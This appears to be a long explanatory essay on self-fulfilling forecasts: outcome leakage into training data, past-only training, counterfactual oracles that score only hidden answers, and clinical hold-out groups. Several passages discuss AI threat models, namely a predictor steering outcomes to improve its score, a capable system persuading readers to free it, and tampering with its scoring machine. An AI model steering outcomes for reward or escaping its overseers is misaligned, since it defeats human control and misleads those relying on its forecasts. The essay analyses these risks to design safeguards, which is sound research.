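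A model's training data may already contain the outcome it is asked to predict. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) distinguishes the as-of date, which is the last day whose news a forecast can legitimately use, from the training cutoff. In the example, the as-of date is in March 2018, but the training data includes another 21 months of text, some of which reports the outcome. Deleting the question from the training data doesn't remove these reports, since newspapers described the event in their own words. Training then rewards the model for recalling the outcome, which doesn't endanger the depositors but produces a poor forecaster.

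When a model trains on many questions, the answer to one can reveal the answer to another. For example, a model that has learned who won an election can infer who won that candidate's party primary. Paleka and colleagues consider sorting the questions by date. This stops the model from learning later events first, but the model then always forecasts just after learning what happened the day before, so it practises only short-range forecasting. They would like a training method that penalises memorising particular events, but don't claim to have one.

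### The "predict the past" proposal

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers past-only training as a defence against a model predicting the output of a hostile AI, rather than against steering. If people ask a powerful language model to predict a text that doesn't exist yet, such as a finished solution to a hard research problem, the model has to estimate who would have written it. Human researchers probably couldn't have finished in time, but a superintelligent AI might have, and a hostile one could forge any evidence that the request describes. So a request for something that people are very unlikely to produce may get the model's best guess at what a hostile AI would write.

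Bayes' rule shows how this depends on dates. Say the model gives a 1% chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists, and a 0.1% chance that people would produce the requested text. If the superintelligence would certainly produce it, the chance that it is the writer is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

Training on old data lowers this figure much more than asking only about the near future, because the chance of such a system is already 1%. If the model's data ended when that chance was one in 100,000, the same calculation gives a figure of about 1%. The proposal is therefore to train only on data from the past and to predict only up to the present.

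The paper predicts that the restriction would hurt competitiveness significantly, because developers could use less of the available data and ask the model for fewer useful things. It suggests collecting datasets now that are rich enough to remain useful for years. It also warns that a model that takes its own existence into account might base its predictions on the assumption that any alternative past must somehow end with people building it.

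Training on all the data and then asking about the past seems easier than using a cutoff, but the model may not interpret the request as intended. For example, a model trained on data up to 2022 has learned that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If the request describes one, the model might predict what would have followed, which is what the user wants. It might also treat the text as fiction, or as evidence that a deceptive superintelligence has manipulated the past. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, there is a fair amount of danger in relying on this approach without a good understanding of how the model interprets the request.

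Another alternative is to filter out AI-written text whatever its date, which would let in recent human writing. The paper gives two reasons to doubt that this would work: even a little AI text that slips through contradicts the pattern the model is supposed to learn, and a hostile AI could get people to write what it wanted. A more obvious problem for preventing steering is that the filter would let in human accounts of what followed a forecast, such as a journalist's report that depositors emptied the bank after Monday's forecast.

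### How later information gets in

If an outcome from after the cutoff leaks into the training data, it inflates the model's scores on old questions and can bring back the reactions that the cutoff was supposed to exclude. It doesn't reward the model for steering outcomes, because it is a fixed label like any other.

Publishers change web pages without changing their dates. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for pages from before November 2021 that returned a database of missile launches. The database was first published in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. Another search result was a 2016 article whose main text contained no later information, but its list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023. Companies also revise past figures. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in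 2002, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer hold the original figures.

The date printed on a page can be wrong. One page in the same audit was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. A developer who filtered pages by printed date would have let it through.

Some predictors search the web before answering, and developers often rely on a search engine's date filter to hide pages from after the cutoff. El Lahib and colleagues tested such filters on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, setting the cutoff to the day each question opened and fetching about 100 pages per question. With Google, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

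They then had a language model forecast 93 questions using different sets of pages. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the worst-leaking ones. The effect on an average question would be smaller, because they chose only questions where at least one page gave away the answer. The same model also judged which pages leaked, so its misreadings could affect both sides of the comparison.

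About 46% of the pages that Google returned for 2021 and 2022 cutoffs contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 27% for 2025, presumably because publishers had had longer to edit the older pages. A developer who chooses an early cutoff to be safe, but collects old pages from today's web, may therefore let in more later information than one who chooses a recent cutoff. Using copies of the web saved before the cutoff avoids this problem.

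Deleting sentences about later events isn't enough, because the choice of pages can also reveal those events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020, the results were full of American politics, an association that dates from the Capitol riot of January 2021. They suggest using simple word matching or an old ranking model, though the results will be somewhat worse. What a page omits can also reveal an outcome. El Lahib and colleagues' filter returned a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war, which nearly settles whether there would be one by 2024.

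Stricter filtering reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasting models, removes search results that mention events after the cutoff. In a random sample of 10,000 results that survived the filter, reviewers found that 137 still contained later facts. At that rate, if leaks were independent, a model that read 50 results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one.

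A set of old questions can give away answers even if no training document contains information from after the cutoff. Suppose a developer collects questions, all written five years before the cutoff, about whether a bank will fail within ten years. If 20% of banks fail over a decade at a steady rate, about 10% of the questions have been answered by the cutoff, all with "yes", and the rest have no answer yet. A model trained on the answered questions learns to predict that every bank will fail. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of question in published test sets. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set, and 10% in another, could be answered just by knowing that they had already resolved. The researchers recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of collection.

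Questions that a program writes from old news can also hint at their answers, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call the judgement subjective. Weak classifiers used shortcuts to get more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions right, and a predictor trained on such questions can learn the same shortcuts.

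Few developers train a language model from scratch. If they start from an existing model, its weights retain what it learned from its earlier training data, including any from after the cutoff date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls this parametric leakage and notes that cleaning the dataset can't fix it.

A vendor's announced cutoff is a rough guide, and may cover only the first stage of training. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the date and place of that month's meeting between Biden and Xi. This suggests that its training data included later material, but the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. The release date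 is a firmer limit, because a released model's weights normally don't change. A strict past-only rule would therefore accept a starting model only if its developer had released it before the rule's cutoff date.

Prompting a newer model to ignore what it learned after the cutoff is a poor substitute for training it only on earlier data. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies prompts that tell the model its memory ends on a certain day and that it must assume it never learned anything later. Such prompts require the model to identify which facts are too recent. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) tested models on selecting events that met a condition and then putting them in order, and most failures came from the selection. GPT-5 made no mistakes when it had enough room to reason. But a model can sort facts by date perfectly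 and still let the recent ones affect its forecast, and Zhang and Stadie cite earlier work in which prompts failed to suppress recall.

### Building a model with a strict date limit

The thorough solution is to train a language model from scratch on dated text. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, did this for every year from 1999 to 2024. They began with 7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web pages, news and scientific papers from before 2000. This is little text for a language model, so they made more than 70 passes through it to train ChronoBERT, which fills in missing words, and about three to train ChronoGPT, which continues a text. They then trained each model further on the text of 2000, saved a copy, continued with 2001, and so on. A researcher can test forecasts for 2010 with the copy from 2009, which was trained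 only on text from before 2010.

One step in this procedure does use hindsight. He et al. kept only text that an automatic classifier from 2024 rated as educational. The text is old, but its selection depended partly on a recent model.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used a much earlier cutoff in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. Scanned books contain modern traces, so Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details. They also built a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because an existing one would have contained modern vocabulary.

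A model trained this way only continues text. Teaching it to answer questions normally takes examples that people or newer models write today, which would bring in modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from the old books. A program rejected any answer containing words that weren't in the source passage, except for a short list of common function words. They used a current model, Claude Opus, to write questions for the first 1,000 answers and had people check them. They then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for several hundred thousand more answers. A current model also filtered the results, so the procedure was not completely free of modern influence.

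Together, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) and Luo and colleagues describe most of the other models of this kind. *Wieszcz-XIX* presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| StoriesLM | 110 million | Various years, 1900–1963 |
| TiMaGPT | About 124 million | Every year, 2011–2022 |
| ChronoGPT | 124 million | Every year, 1999–2024 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Various years, 1913–1946 |
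| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 |

### Checking that the cutoff holds

The simplest way to check whether a model's training data stops at its cutoff is to ask it about later events. Songrun He and colleagues gave each yearly version of ChronoBERT sentences about presidential inaugurations with the president's name missing. No version correctly named a president first elected after its cutoff. The 2020 version correctly answered "Trump" for the 2024 election, but that name was already in its training data.

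Such a test shows little if the model also fails on events before its cutoff. The 1999 version of ChronoBERT answered "Roosevelt" for 1992, so its failure to name later presidents is weak evidence of a clean dataset. Wrong answers can also be evidence of later text, even when the score is perfect. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test for versions of ChronoGPT that follow instructions. The 1999 version named none of the five later winners correctly, which counts as a perfect result. But its answer for 2020 was "Obama", who was an Illinois state senator in 1999. This suggests that its training data included some later text. The paper acknowledges that wrong publication dates can let such text into the data.

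Luo and colleagues used a larger test of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They first measured the probability each model gave to the words in a description of each event. For the historical models, this probability began to fall for events around the cutoff and stayed lower for later ones, while for a modern model it stayed flat. This shows that the cutoff affects the model, but the test could miss a small leak because a few leaked events would hardly change the average.

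They therefore also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year of each. The better-performing version of TypewriterLM correctly answered 6.2% of the questions about earlier events and 0.1% of those about later ones. When the year didn't have to be right, it answered 20.3% and 0.6% correctly. The rate for later events is low partly because the model can't explain most earlier events either. If it explains leaked events correctly as often as earlier ones, about 3% of the later events had leaked (0.6% divided by 20.3%), though a few of the correct answers may have been guesses.

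Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to particular volumes. The library's catalogue dated journals and other series by the year they began, so a volume from the 1960s could be dated before 1913. They also report that Talkie-1930 could name the American president of 1936.

Asking a forecaster to state outcomes can miss a leak, because the leak may shift its probabilities without letting it state the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a paper on models that read central-bank statements, describes probes that give a model only a date and ask what happened next. Comparing the answers with chance can mislead, because a model that always says inflation will rise looks well informed in a year when it rose every quarter. The paper therefore also compares versions of one model with successive training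 cutoffs, to see whether each does better on outcomes that its training text could have contained.

Many developers instead compare a model's forecasting scores before and after its cutoff, and treat a drop as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so that none could have seen an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge becomes outdated, so scores fall over time even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that the two effects can't be separated using scores alone. If a model's average Brier loss on questions from before its cutoff is 0.15, its loss without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1, however many questions one adds.

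Even small leaks can reduce a predictor's loss disproportionately. Suppose an honest forecast would have been 0.3 and the event happened, for a squared-error loss of 0.49. If leaked hints move the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.65, the loss falls by three quarters, to about 0.12. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome reduces the loss by a fraction w(2 − w).

Zhang and Stadie checked this by deliberately leaking outcomes into training data. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens, except that documents about certain questions included the outcome in one copy's data and omitted it from the other's. Leaking the outcome in one document per question lowered the average loss by about 0.01, compared with about 0.04 for 16 documents and 0.063 for 64. The effect was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest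 fifth, though the formula overestimated the effect on the hardest.

One way to measure leakage is to compare the suspect model with a clean model, which can't have seen any of the answers. Suppose the suspect model's loss is 0.06 higher on the newer questions than on the older ones, while the clean model's is 0.04 higher because its knowledge goes stale. The 0.02 difference is the estimated leakage. This assumes that both models' knowledge goes stale at the same rate. If the clean model is too weak to get worse with time, the method overestimates the suspect model's leakage.

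The other method is to look for a sudden jump in loss at the cutoff date, since knowledge goes stale gradually but memorised outcomes stop at once. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its documented cutoff of December 2025, and they read it as a sign that scores on earlier questions are inflated. The jump also indicates that the model's memory of outcomes ends about where the developer says, which is reassuring for someone checking a past-only rule. The absence of a jump is harder to interpret. The main comparison found none at the documented cutoffs of four leading models, but the smallest effects its tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.05 to 0.11. Some of those tests could have missed an effect as large as the one produced by planting 64 documents per question.

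## Learning after release without learning from released predictions

Outcome blinding lets a developer keep collecting data after a predictor's release, as long as no outcome of a released prediction reaches training. The simplest version, strict blinding, uses no outcomes from after the release. Withheld-prediction training uses some post-release outcomes, but only for questions where nobody saw the predictor's answer.

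### Strict blinding

A developer who follows strict blinding can still give the predictor new inputs. A hospital can show its model how the ages and illnesses of its patients have changed, as long as it leaves out what happened to them. This is easy in a table with a separate column for outcomes but much harder in text, because an article about a bank's latest accounts may mention that depositors are taking their money out. For a language model, strict blinding therefore comes close to past-only training. Table inputs can also reveal outcomes. For example, a bank's deposits this month help to predict a run next month, but they also show how depositors reacted to the last forecast.

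The main drawback of strict blinding is that the predictor goes out of date. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) simulated a medical risk score in a population whose true risks slowly changed. When nobody updated the score, as under strict blinding, the cost per patient rose as its estimates became less accurate. Refitting the score to patients whose doctors had already used it was worse, raising the cost dramatically. Both approaches did worse than a method that learned from patients who had no score.

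### Scoring only the answers that nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their version of this method a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is a system that can only answer questions. The procedure for each question is as follows.

1. The model answers, and a computer stores the answer where nobody can read it.
2. A random draw that the model can't predict decides whether to release the answer.
3. If the answer goes out, the developer never scores it.
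4. If it stays hidden, nobody ever reads it. A program waits for the outcome, scores the answer and updates the model.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that this is ordinary training on labelled examples, except that the examples are a random sample of live questions. The sample has to be drawn after the model answers. To explain why, Dai quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that if the model can't tell which questions will become training data, those questions can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a model that does well on questions whose answers are hidden should also do well on those whose answers are released. Doing well here means accurately predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer.

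Let f₀ be the chance of the event when nobody reads the answer, and w the fraction of answers that the developer withholds. The expected Brier loss per question is

w[(q − f₀)² + f₀(1 − f₀)],

and its slope is 2w(q − f₀). The steering term has gone, because f₀ doesn't depend on q. Withholding fewer answers makes training slower but doesn't change the answer it aims for. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so influencing the first gains nothing.

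This protection also covers choosing between models, unlike the protection from ordinary training on fixed labels. In the example of the newspaper that forecasts bank runs, runs happen in 25% of weeks when it prints nothing. On hidden answers, a model that always says 0 has an expected loss of 0.25, one that says 0.4 has 0.21, and one that says 0.25 has the lowest possible loss, about 0.19. A developer who compared the first two models on released answers would keep the one that says 0. On hidden answers, the developer would keep the one that says 0.4, but the protection holds only if every comparison uses hidden answers, including the last one before release.

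Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the procedure on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. With the prediction hidden, the companies earned 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25. With the prediction public, a company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones. For a company that would have earned 6 with the prediction hidden, the trained network predicts 6, investors react, and the company earns 7.8. The self-consistent prediction would have been 10.5. Across all 26 companies, a perfectly trained network has a mean squared error of about 19 on its public predictions. That is a typical error of more than 4, when profits average 12.5 before investors react. More training can't reduce this error, because the network is trained to predict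 what companies earn when its predictions are hidden, and it already does that perfectly.

The same paper has a second design that scores released answers but restricts the system to a short list of answers that people consider harmless. The restriction is meant to stop a very capable system from writing a message that manipulates its readers. It does little for probability forecasts, since the newspaper's model steers depositors with just the number 0. Armstrong and O'Rourke say this design works worst on questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely event likely.

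*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only within the system's own planning. The system works out which answer would be most accurate if nobody read it, but people still read every answer. The system therefore has to rely on its model of what happens when nobody reads the answer, and there are no real hidden cases to check that model against.

### What withholding costs in labels

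The developer can learn from only a small part of what happens. Suppose the predictor answers 1,000 questions a month and the event happens in 30% of cases. With n hidden answers, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.3 × 0.7/n).

| Share withheld | Labels per month | Standard error after one month | Months until the standard error is about 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0.10 | 26 |
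| 10% | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.02 | 1 |

At 2%, a month of data is barely enough to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 20% or 40%. Pooling several months helps if the rate is stable, but a developer who expected it to be stable wouldn't need new labels. These figures are also for a single overall rate, but a predictor has to distinguish between different kinds of question. If 20 labels are spread evenly over ten kinds of bank, each kind gets two. Rare events are even harder to learn about, because an event that happens 1% of the time would give about one positive case every five months at 20 labels a month.

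The training questions must be drawn at random from those whose answers readers would otherwise see. Training on questions that the developer happened not to publish would save labels, but those questions may differ from the published ones. If a newspaper printed forecasts only for banks that look shaky and used the rest for training, the model would get no new data about shaky banks, which are the ones that matter.

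Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one draw, with the scores added up. For the newspaper, this would mean hiding a whole edition's forecasts at once. That would also remove a source of contamination, because depositors at one bank may panic when they read a bad forecast for another. However, outcomes from the same week tend to be correlated, so 20 labels from one hidden edition give the developer less information than 20 from separate weeks.

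Some questions don't produce a usable label when the answer stays hidden. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the question is whether a medical treatment will work. If nobody tries the treatment unless the system recommends it, there is no outcome to score a hidden answer against. So the people running the procedure have to commit in advance to testing the treatment when the answer is hidden, and to defining success precisely enough for a program to check.

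Withholding a forecast can influence readers. If a newspaper prints a forecast for a bank every Monday and then leaves a blank, depositors may assume the worst. Outcomes in the hidden cases then reflect the reaction to the blank, and may be very different from what would happen if there were no forecasts. The newspaper could reduce this problem by covering a changing selection of banks, so that no reader expects to find a particular one.

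### What it costs in accuracy: an epidemic warning

Suppose a health agency publishes a yearly forecast of the probability of an epidemic. The chance of an epidemic is 60% if nobody reads a warning or if the forecast is below 0.5. If the agency publishes 0.5 or more, people get vaccinated and the chance falls to 20%.

A predictor trained only on hidden answers learns that the chance of an epidemic is 60%. When the agency publishes that forecast, the chance falls to 20%. The forecast is therefore off by 40 percentage points every year, and no amount of data will correct it. No other published forecast would be right either, because the chance is 60% after any forecast below 50% and 20% after any forecast of 50% or more.

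| How the developer trains | Published forecast | Chance of an epidemic | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On hidden answers only | 0.6 | 20% | 0.32 |
| On last year's outcomes, whatever was published | 0.6 and 0.2 in turn | 20% and 60% in turn | 0.36 on average |
| By rewarding the score of released forecasts | 0.5 | 20% | 0.25 |

Retraining on each year's outcomes never settles here, so the agency issues a warning only every other year. The blinded predictor is more accurate than the retrained one and better for public health. A predictor rewarded for its score on released forecasts scores best, by forecasting exactly 0.5, which always has a loss of 0.25. That forecast also happens to prevent epidemics, but a forecast of 0.499 scores almost as well and leaves the risk at 60%, so the reward barely favors the harmless forecast.

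The seriousness of the 40-point error depends on how readers use the forecast. Officials deciding whether to start a vaccination campaign need to know the risk if they do nothing, and 60% is the correct figure. A family deciding whether to cancel a trip needs to know the risk after the campaign, which is only a third of that figure. The agency could avoid misleading either group by publishing the number as "60% if nobody acts on this forecast", since readers might otherwise mistake the blinded answer for an ordinary forecast.

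A model can also lose its users' trust. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that clinicians may stop using a model that looks wrong only because treatment worked. If the public ignored the agency's warnings after several years without an epidemic, the risk would return to 60% and the forecast would become accurate.

Withholding forecasts also does harm. Each warning that the agency withholds raises the chance of an epidemic from 20% to 60%, so withholding ten warnings leads to four extra epidemics on average. A health agency therefore probably can't withhold any forecasts, although a forecaster of football results can withhold as many as it likes.

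### When several predictors learn at once

Hiding one predictor's answer doesn't help much if readers can get a similar answer elsewhere. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that if several groups build such systems and make their random draws independently, each system learns from events that the others' released answers have influenced. The commenter expected the systems to end up making manipulative predictions.

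The bank example suggests a milder result. Suppose two newspapers each hide 10% of their forecasts independently, and depositors react to a printed forecast in the same way whichever paper it comes from. When the first paper hides its forecast, the second still prints one 90% of the time. If both models give the same answer q, the hidden cases have an average run rate of

0.9(0.2 + 0.5q) + 0.1 × 0.25.

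The two models settle where this equals q, at about 0.37. A single blinded paper would have settled at 0.25, and ordinary retraining at 0.4. So the second paper undoes most of the blinding's effect, but it doesn't restore the reward for steering, because neither model's hidden answer affects its own label.

Losing the blinding can still be disastrous. In the bank example, the bank fails 98% of the time if a published forecast reaches 0.3 and 10% of the time otherwise. If a single blinded newspaper starts out too alarmed, it learns from the cases where its forecast is hidden that the bank then fails only 10% of the time, and the panic ends. If two newspapers both start out alarmed, each sees the bank fail in about 89% of the cases where its own forecast is hidden, because the other's is usually published. Both go on publishing 0.89, and the panic continues indefinitely.

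Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second system the same question after a draw has hidden the first system's answer. Otherwise the first system learns to predict a world in which people read the second system's answer.

The remedy is for all the systems to hide their answers for the same cases, which requires competitors to share a random draw. If each system chose independently, a developer could still learn from the cases that every system happened to hide, but there would be few of them. If each system hid 10% of its answers, 1,000 cases would include an average of 10 hidden by both of two systems, or one hidden by all of three.

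Hospitals already have this problem. OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The researchers tested retraining a model after use, building a new model where another had been in use, and running two models at once. They found that acting on predictions could make models perform worse. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* concludes that hospitals need to track which patients predictions have affected. Without these records, hospitals cannot identify the outcomes that predictions did not influence.

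### Whether anyone can isolate the scoring

The procedure assumes that a hidden answer affects nothing except its own score. In the discussion of Dai's post, AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, and a capable enough system might tamper with it. Making the machine harder to tamper with would still leave people running a system that is looking for ways to hurt them.

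Wei Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller if a computer only stores the answer and later measures its distance from an independently produced label. Another commenter added that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't push a model towards tampering. Training might still produce a model that tampers, but that is a separate problem that also arises for every other rule.

For today's predictors, ordinary failures are more likely. An employee might see a hidden forecast of 0.98 and warn a friend to move their savings. Or a clerk might know the model's prediction when deciding whether Wednesday's queue counted as a bank run. Dai requires that the person who produces the label not see the predictor's answer, though they may see the question.

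If a leak lets people read a fraction λ of the supposedly hidden answers, the average chance of the event across all those answers, read and unread, becomes (1 − λ)f₀ + λf(q), and the slope of the loss regains a steering term, λf′(q)(1 − 2q). A 5% leak therefore restores 5% of the original reward for steering. In the bank example, this barely moves the best-scoring answer, from 0.25 to about 0.247.

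That calculation covers a system whose only output is a probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent system that could write at least one message that would persuade its readers to set it free and let it collect the maximum reward. Such a system could gain from even a rare leak. Dai considers the paper's claim that its designs are "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading, and lists problems that hiding answers doesn't solve. For example, the system might predict that a hostile government or AI will one day control its labels, and give the answers that this future controller would reward. It could also perform badly while adjusting to a change in the world.

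### How clinical risk scores spoil their own data

Medicine has the most practical experience of this problem. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, treatment changes the patients' outcomes, and the hospital later updates the score using those patients' records. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that a good score prompts treatment that prevents the event it predicted, which makes its predictions look wrong. They add that the more the score and the treatment improve outcomes, the faster the score appears to degrade, and that refitting it to new data may not be the best response.

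*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates what goes wrong when a hospital refits a risk score to outcomes that the score has influenced. Suppose a certain drug raises the risk of an emergency admission, and the score correctly reflects this. Doctors see high scores and take their patients off the drug, so fewer of them end up in hospital. A new score fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and these better outcomes will rate the drug as fairly safe. If it replaces the old score, doctors lose their reason to stop the drug. The same problem arises with vaccination. If people get vaccinated because influenza was rated a serious risk, it will look like a minor risk in the next assessment.

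Repeated refitting may never settle on a stable score. Liley and colleagues also show that fitting the score with a better method can make the score appear to perform worse in use. A hospital might therefore keep an inferior score instead of adopting the improved one.

Even a score that settles may be a poor guide to treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and a doctor who treats in proportion to the score. A self-consistent score might be 30%, which would be accurate because the patient would get moderate treatment and then have a 30% risk. But the blinded answer is more useful here, because the doctor would treat more aggressively after seeing the true untreated risk of 50%.

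Feedback in the other direction is more dangerous. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers an artificial lung machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on old records predicts a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, so they don't get the machine, and they die. The next model, trained on these deaths, predicts a 0% chance. If the technology has meanwhile improved enough to save many such patients, later models won't learn this from the records, because these patients still don't get the machine.

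### Hold-out groups

Liley and colleagues suggest calculating no score for a random group of patients and updating the score using only those patients' data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues develop this proposal in detail. The method is withheld-prediction training in a clinical setting, except that the hospital never computes the prediction. The held-out patients still get treatment according to the best practice available without a score.

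The hospital can't avoid this trouble by using patients who had a score but went untreated. Most of them went untreated because their score was low. Untreated patients with high scores are likely to be unusual in other ways, such as being too frail for the treatment.

A hold-out group works only if the score doesn't influence the treatment of the people in it. Doctors who regularly use a score may learn which patients it flags and start to apply the same reasoning to patients who have no score. Assigning whole clinics or separate teams of doctors to the hold-out group would prevent this within one round of updating, but doctors who remember what they learned could still apply it to hold-out patients in the next round.

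The right size for the group depends on a trade-off. Let N be the total number of patients, n the number held out, k₁ the average cost of a patient treated without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost of a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. The hospital wants to minimise

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

If k₂(n) = c + a/n, so that it falls towards a floor c as n grows, the best size is √(aN/(k₁ − c)). Four times as many patients therefore need a hold-out group only twice as large, so the share of people who go without a score shrinks as the population grows. When in doubt, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend choosing a larger group, because an oversized group adds costs at a steady rate, while one that is too small can produce a bad score for everybody else.

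The worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Women with a high score take aspirin, which lowers the risk. In a population of five million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, refitting the score every five years involves about 400,000 women. Two estimation methods gave best hold-out sizes of 10,271 and 13,313, each about 3% of the women. The expected number of cases was nearly the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size doesn't matter much.

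The same figures can be used to estimate the harm to the held-out women. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give two slightly different estimates of the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%. On these estimates, holding out 10,271 women causes roughly 17 to 32 additional cases over five years, while having a score prevents about 600 to 1,200. The numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers didn't have the original patient data and built synthetic data to resemble it. They also state that aspirin reduces the risk to 63% of its untreated level but use 37% in the calculation. If 63% is right, both the benefit of the score and the harm of going without it are smaller.

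### The ethics of withholding a score

Those 17 to 32 women would have been better off with a score that the hospital already had. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that withholding it looks ethically doubtful, but argue that having no hold-out group can be worse, because the errors of an outdated or biased score then affect all the patients instead of a few. Under their assumptions, the total harm from errors grows in proportion to the population if the hospital never updates the score, or updates it on everyone. With a hold-out group and well-chosen update times, the harm grows only as the population size to the power of two thirds, so a population eight times as large has four times the harm instead of eight.

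The argument compares totals, so it is strongest where going without a score does little harm to any one person. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give tooth decay and minor sexually transmitted infections as examples. They acknowledge that if even one patient going without a score would be unacceptable, the hospital must accept a worse score for everyone. Asking for consent would make the practice fairer, but patients who agree to go without a score may differ from those who refuse, in which case the group without scores would no longer be random.

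A hold-out group resembles a clinical trial that never ends. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend a trial before a model is in general use, in which some hospitals or units use the model and others don't. They concede that these trials are often expensive, hard to organise or unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end. A permanent hold-out group avoids the delay but exposes some patients to worse care for as long as the score is in use.

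The argument for hold-out groups also relies on the assumption that a more accurate score leads to better treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be false. In its example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of the side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to patients with good prospects. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it would help more.

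An invented example shows why the usual checks would miss this. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 70% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 50% chance if treated, or 30% if not. The centre used to treat everyone, so the model predicts 70% and 50%. Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.60 before the new policy. It rises to 0.70 once the centre stops treating fast-growing tumours, although 20 more of every 100 patients in that group die within six months.

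Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with two groups of patients, the AUC never falls after release if the treatment harms neither group and doctors reserve it for patients with good predicted outcomes, however accurate the model was before. If instead nobody got the treatment before release and doctors start giving it to high-risk patients, a drop in AUC is a sign that the model is helping. They also show that a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after release is useless for decisions, because the outcomes in each group can't have changed. These proofs assume that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, which is rarely true, but they are enough to show that a hospital can't use accuracy after release to decide whether to keep a model.

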